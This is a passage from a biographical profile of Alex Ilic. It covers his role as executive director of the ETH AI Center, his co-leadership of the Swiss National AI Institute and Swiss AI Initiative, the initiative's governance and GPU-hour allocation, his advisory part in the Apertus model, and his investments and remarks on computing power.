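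In later biographies, GESDA, RegHorizon and the 2024 Berlin Science Week call him a co-founder of the centre as well as its executive director. These biographies are not three independent sources, because the GESDA and Berlin texts are almost identical and organisers usually get such biographies from the speakers themselves.

The description isn't necessarily wrong. The announcement names no founders, and Ilic was in charge from the day the centre opened. In an interview soon afterwards he said "we have set up this centre", though "we" could mean ETH. People who build an organisation from its first day often call themselves co-founders, and universities have no fixed rule for the word. But the documents from 2020 support only "first executive director", and nothing in them shows that the centre was his idea.

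### What Ilic wanted the centre to do

In *Artificial intelligence won't replace humans*, his interview with Swissinfo, the Swiss public broadcaster's international service, Ilic said the centre aimed for AI to be trustworthy, inclusive and widely accessible. He meant that developers should involve different groups of the population equally and respect people's individual rights, and that small and medium-sized firms should be able to use AI as well as large companies. He wanted to use examples from medicine to show the public that AI supports people and does not replace them.

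He also explained why ETH needed another centre when many of its institutes already did AI research. He argued that a problem such as climate change sometimes requires changes to existing methods, and that the new methods then make further applications possible. This requires the people who know the problem to work with those who develop the methods, which the pandemic was making difficult. Ilic told a press conference that he hoped to have 100 professorships in the near future, more than three times the number at the opening.

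Ilic rejected the idea that technology is neutral and said that anyone who designs something new bears some responsibility for it. A professor of ethics sat on the centre's steering committee to check that its work followed basic principles. Ilic left open whether AI needs new ethical foundations or whether the existing ones are enough. He said that scores of guidelines already existed and that the centre should help bring clarity.

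Swissinfo asked Ilic who should have access to AI with military uses, and whether the centre would advise companies on how others might use their technology. He replied that European values should influence the development of AI, and that the centre would train people who would take those values into their later jobs. He did not name any use that the centre would refuse to support.

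## Present roles at ETH Zurich and in Swiss AI

In 2026, Ilic still appears to be executive director of the ETH AI Center, which opened six years earlier. He also helps run the Swiss National AI Institute (SNAI) and the research programme it operates, the Swiss AI Initiative. ETH Zurich shares the institute with EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne.

The evidence for his main post is slightly indirect. Swiss AI Initiative's *Organization* (2026), a web page, lists him under the ETH AI Center but does not give his title. ETH AI Center's *Associate to the Directors* (2026), an advertisement from May, mentions an executive director but gives no name. Netzwoche's *Big Tech buhlt um die besten KI-Talente der Schweiz* (2026), an October article in a Swiss IT magazine, describes Andreas Krause, the chairman since 2020, as head of the centre. None of these sources suggests that the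 executive director has changed, and ETH would probably have announced a successor, as it announced Ilic's appointment.

### The centre's growth and its second director

The centre grew fastest at the start. It had 29 professors when it opened and about 102 by December 2021, with members in all 16 of ETH's departments, according to the ETH Zurich Foundation, which raises donations for the university. It took little more than a year to reach the 100 professors Ilic had hoped for. The centre gave the number as "over 120" in both February 2025 and May 2026.

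Most of the new members must have been professors who already worked at ETH, since no university creates 70 chairs in one field in a year. The figures also may not be quite comparable, because the 29 were core members only and the later totals may include associate members. The centre also counts more than 1,500 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. That is about 12 for each professor, roughly the size of a research group, so most probably work for the member professors and not for the centre.

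The centre's own staff is much smaller. Its February 2025 job advertisement, *Co-Director ETH AI Center*, describes a team of more than 20. The centre wanted to expand its leadership because ETH and EPFL had just launched SNAI. The co-director would lead the team, manage the budget, raise money, decide which projects got the centre's shared engineers and project managers, and work on strategy with the executive director and the chairman.

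The advertisement does not define Ilic's share of the work, but a colleague who runs daily operations would leave him more time for strategy and SNAI. He has kept some programmes under his direct control. The ETH AI Center's 2026 advertisement *Academic Programs Lead* describes a manager who reports to the executive director and handles grants of computing time and partnerships with other universities.

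It is not clear who became co-director, but somebody had presumably taken the post by May 2026, when the centre was looking for an assistant to work with both directors.

Outsiders loosely call both Ilic and Krause "head" of the center. The programme of the February 2025 Public AI Congress lists Ilic as "Head of ETH AI Center", and Netzwoche uses the German equivalent for Krause.

### The Swiss National AI Institute

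ETH Zurich and EPFL launched the Swiss AI Initiative in December 2023 to develop foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. They later founded SNAI to run the initiative and keep it going for longer. The institute existed by February 2025, when the centre described it in an advertisement as "recently launched".

The two universities explained their reasons in the ETH Board's announcement *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*. Other countries were investing heavily in AI and in the computers it needs. By some estimates, only a few hundred people in the world knew how to develop the largest models, so Switzerland had to train more specialists as well as do research. The universities also wanted an open, transparent Swiss language model that small firms could use without building their own. Together, their AI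 centres could draw on more than 70 professors specialising in AI.

The initiative began with 10 million GPU hours. A GPU hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor, the type of chip on which researchers train most large models. The chips are in Alps, a supercomputer at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) that has just over 10,000 of them. If the initiative had the whole machine to itself, its starting allowance would last

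10,000,000 GPU hours ÷ 10,000 GPUs = 1,000 hours,

or about six weeks.

The ETH Board, which supervises the two universities and several federal research institutes, later allocated CHF 20 million to the initiative for 2025 to 2028, an average of CHF 5 million a year. The universities and outside funders contribute additional funding. EPFL AI Center's *Swiss AI Initiative* mentions CHF 20 million twice in one paragraph, first as the investment that made SNAI possible and then as support for the initiative. A reader could add these up to CHF 40 million, but the ETH Board's announcement contains only one such sum.

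The computer time may be worth more than the cash. At an assumed CHF 2 per GPU hour, the first 10 million hours would cost CHF 20 million, as much as the whole four-year grant. The initiative then planned to hand out another 10 to 20 million hours in 2025 and the same in 2026. Each year's allocation would be 11% to 23% of what Alps could supply if every chip ran all year.

Researchers apply for this time in two ways. Projects that need more than 500,000 GPU hours compete in a call held twice a year, and the winners have a year to use their hours. The fourth of these calls opened on 3 August 2026, with full proposals due on 14 September. Smaller projects can apply at any time and run for six months.

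SNAI has two executive co-directors, one from each university. The founding announcement named Ilic and Scarlet Schwiderski-Grosche, then executive director of the EPFL AI Center, to lead its operational management. The EPFL co-director may have changed since then, as EPFL AI Center's *Executive Director* (2026) advertised Schwiderski-Grosche's post at the centre in January 2026. An undated team page, EPFL AI Center's *Pioneering AI, transforming futures*, still listed her in May, but it may have been out of date. If she has left, her successor at the centre would be the obvious choice as Ilic's co-director.

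### Who decides in the Swiss AI Initiative

The initiative's steering committee sets the strategy, shapes the research areas and allocates resources. According to the 2026 page, its six voting members are professors: Krause, Ana Klimovic and Siddhartha Mishra from ETH Zurich, and Martin Jaggi, Pascal Frossard and Antoine Bosselut from EPFL. Joost VandeVondele of CSCS is an observer. Ilic and Martin Rajman make up the executive committee.

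The page also labels Ilic and Rajman "Steering Committee", but not "Voting Member". Perhaps they attend the meetings without a vote. The label could also be a mistake, because the page lists Rajman at the ETH AI Center, while an older version of the Swiss AI Initiative's website listed him at EPFL. That version, marked 2025, called Ilic "coordination lead" and Rajman his deputy. The professors' committee already decided on strategy and resources then, and also appointed the scientists who led each research area. Ilic now has a more senior-sounding title, but neither version lists him as having a vote.

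His authority is therefore mostly executive. If a climate group and a medical group both want the same million GPU hours, the professors choose between them, and Ilic's job is to implement their decision. He can still influence the outcome because his office helps prepare the meetings, and whoever prepares a meeting helps determine which options are discussed. In May 2026, the centre sought an assistant to manage SNAI's governance meetings with EPFL. The equal split of votes may also give him influence, since neither university can outvote the other and somebody has to negotiate a compromise when they disagree.

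Universities outside this arrangement have less say. The initiative involves more than 800 researchers from over ten Swiss institutions, but ETH Zurich and EPFL hold all six votes. The Swiss Science Council's *Synergise. Strategise. Realise* (May 2026) records a perception that the initiative benefits the ETH domain, the group of institutions under the ETH Board, more than the country as a whole. That perception is not a measure of who received computer time, but the rules for applicants lend it some support. A team needs a key member from the ETH domain to get a large grant, but a member from any Swiss academic institution is enough for a small one.

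The telecommunications company Swisscom is SNAI's strategic partner, and the watchmaker Audemars Piguet and the private bank Julius Bär are industry members, according to EPFL AI Center's *Advancing AI*. Ilic's years of selling Dacuda's software to manufacturers should have prepared him well for finding and keeping such partners.

### His part in Apertus

The founding announcement promised Switzerland's first national language model and mentioned building models with more than 50 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. EPFL, ETH Zurich and CSCS released the national model, Apertus, in September 2025.

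The Apertus technical report lists Ilic among the advisors, not the leads or the core team. This fits his position in the initiative, where Bosselut, Jaggi and Imanol Schlag were the scientific leads for advanced language models. Ilic helped run the organisation behind Apertus but was not one of the model's main developers. Anchisi (2026) reported in *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant* that the latest version, Apertus 1.5, became available in September 2026 in Lumo, the AI assistant of the Swiss company Proton, giving the researchers their first direct feedback from real-world use.

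### Teaching, advice and investments

EPFL's staff page lists Ilic as a teacher of the Entrepreneurial Leadership Project, a spring course for students who want to turn research into a company. EPFL offers it with Talent Kick, a programme of the Kick Foundation for student entrepreneurs. The page has no date, so he may no longer teach the course.

He has also served on the anticipation committee of GESDA, the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator, a foundation that tries to prepare diplomats for coming scientific advances. GESDA's profile of him, marked 2024, lists him as both chair and member of the committee. His role as coordinator of the Zurich unit of ELLIS is undated.

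For several years, Ilic's biographies have called him an investor, including b2match's *Alex Ilic*, a speaker profile for the Deeptech Investor Summit that was online in November 2024. The names of his investments come from a weaker source, me.sh's *Alex Ilic*, an undated profile compiled by software from other websites. It calls him a co-founder and board member of the investment firm S2S Ventures. It also links him to Advertima, a Swiss company that makes computer vision software for shops, without specifying whether he is an investor, a board member or both. Company records would be needed to confirm that he still holds these positions.

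An investor can be useful to a research centre that wants to help start companies, because investors know what other investors will ask. But the two roles can conflict. If Ilic owned shares in a start-up that applied for the centre's support, he would gain from the centre choosing it over a better applicant. He might also hear about promising research, or meet student founders through his course, before other investors did. There is no evidence that any of this has happened. The steering committee's control over resources is a safeguard, at least for large grants of computer time, on which he has no vote.

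The usual remedy is to declare one's holdings and stay out of decisions that affect them. Ilic's biographies do not list his holdings or mention such an arrangement, and it is unclear what ETH requires him to disclose or whether any of it must be public.

The centre has a similar difficulty with large technology companies. Google donated CHF 500,000 to it in 2026 and supported three ETH doctoral researchers with money and mentors, according to Netzwoche's summary of a report in the newspaper *NZZ*. Krause told *NZZ* that a large share of the centre's graduates go to big technology companies, which he considered a problem for Switzerland's digital sovereignty, its ability to develop and control its own technology. There are no exact figures on how many do so. Ilic had told Swissinfo soon after the centre opened that its graduates would take European values into their later jobs. If Krause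 is right, many of those jobs are at American companies, where a new employee may have little influence over how the company uses its technology.

### Computing power

Since 2023 Ilic has often spoken publicly about AI policy. That year, according to DLD, he joined a panel on generative AI in Europe at the DLD AI Summit with the heads of other AI organisations, including Andreas Liebl of appliedAI and Daniel Gillblad of AI Sweden. In February 2025 he spoke at the Public AI Congress at the École normale supérieure in Paris.

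In his most striking recent remark, Ilic reportedly said that within a decade "we" would probably need 20 to 100 times as much computing power as now. The quotation appears in zuerich.pages.dev's *Key AI Leaders & Researchers*, a directory updated in April 2026, without the original interview. The directory is not very reliable. It calls Ilic a managing director, lists both Krause and another professor, Thomas Hofmann, as director of the ETH AI Center, and turns Ilic's range into "100x" in its headline. The quotation may be accurate but is best treated as second-hand, and "we" could mean ETH, Swiss researchers or the whole country.

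To reach 20 times today's computing power in ten years, Switzerland would have to add about 35% every year. Reaching 100 times would take about 58% a year, or doubling every 18 months. Scaling up Alps alone by this much would take the equivalent of 200,000 to 1 million of its present chips. Newer chips will do more work each, so fewer would be needed. If they were ten times as fast, 20,000 to 100,000 would be enough.

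The Swiss Science Council's report supports Ilic's case for more computing power. The Council found that researchers often consider the computers available to universities inadequate, and that some work with companies to get better access. But it also reports a view that Switzerland's natural resources are insufficient, or too expensive, for supercomputing on the scale of other countries. If that is right, Switzerland could not meet even the lower end of Ilic's estimate at home, and its researchers would have to rent some capacity abroad or depend more on companies.
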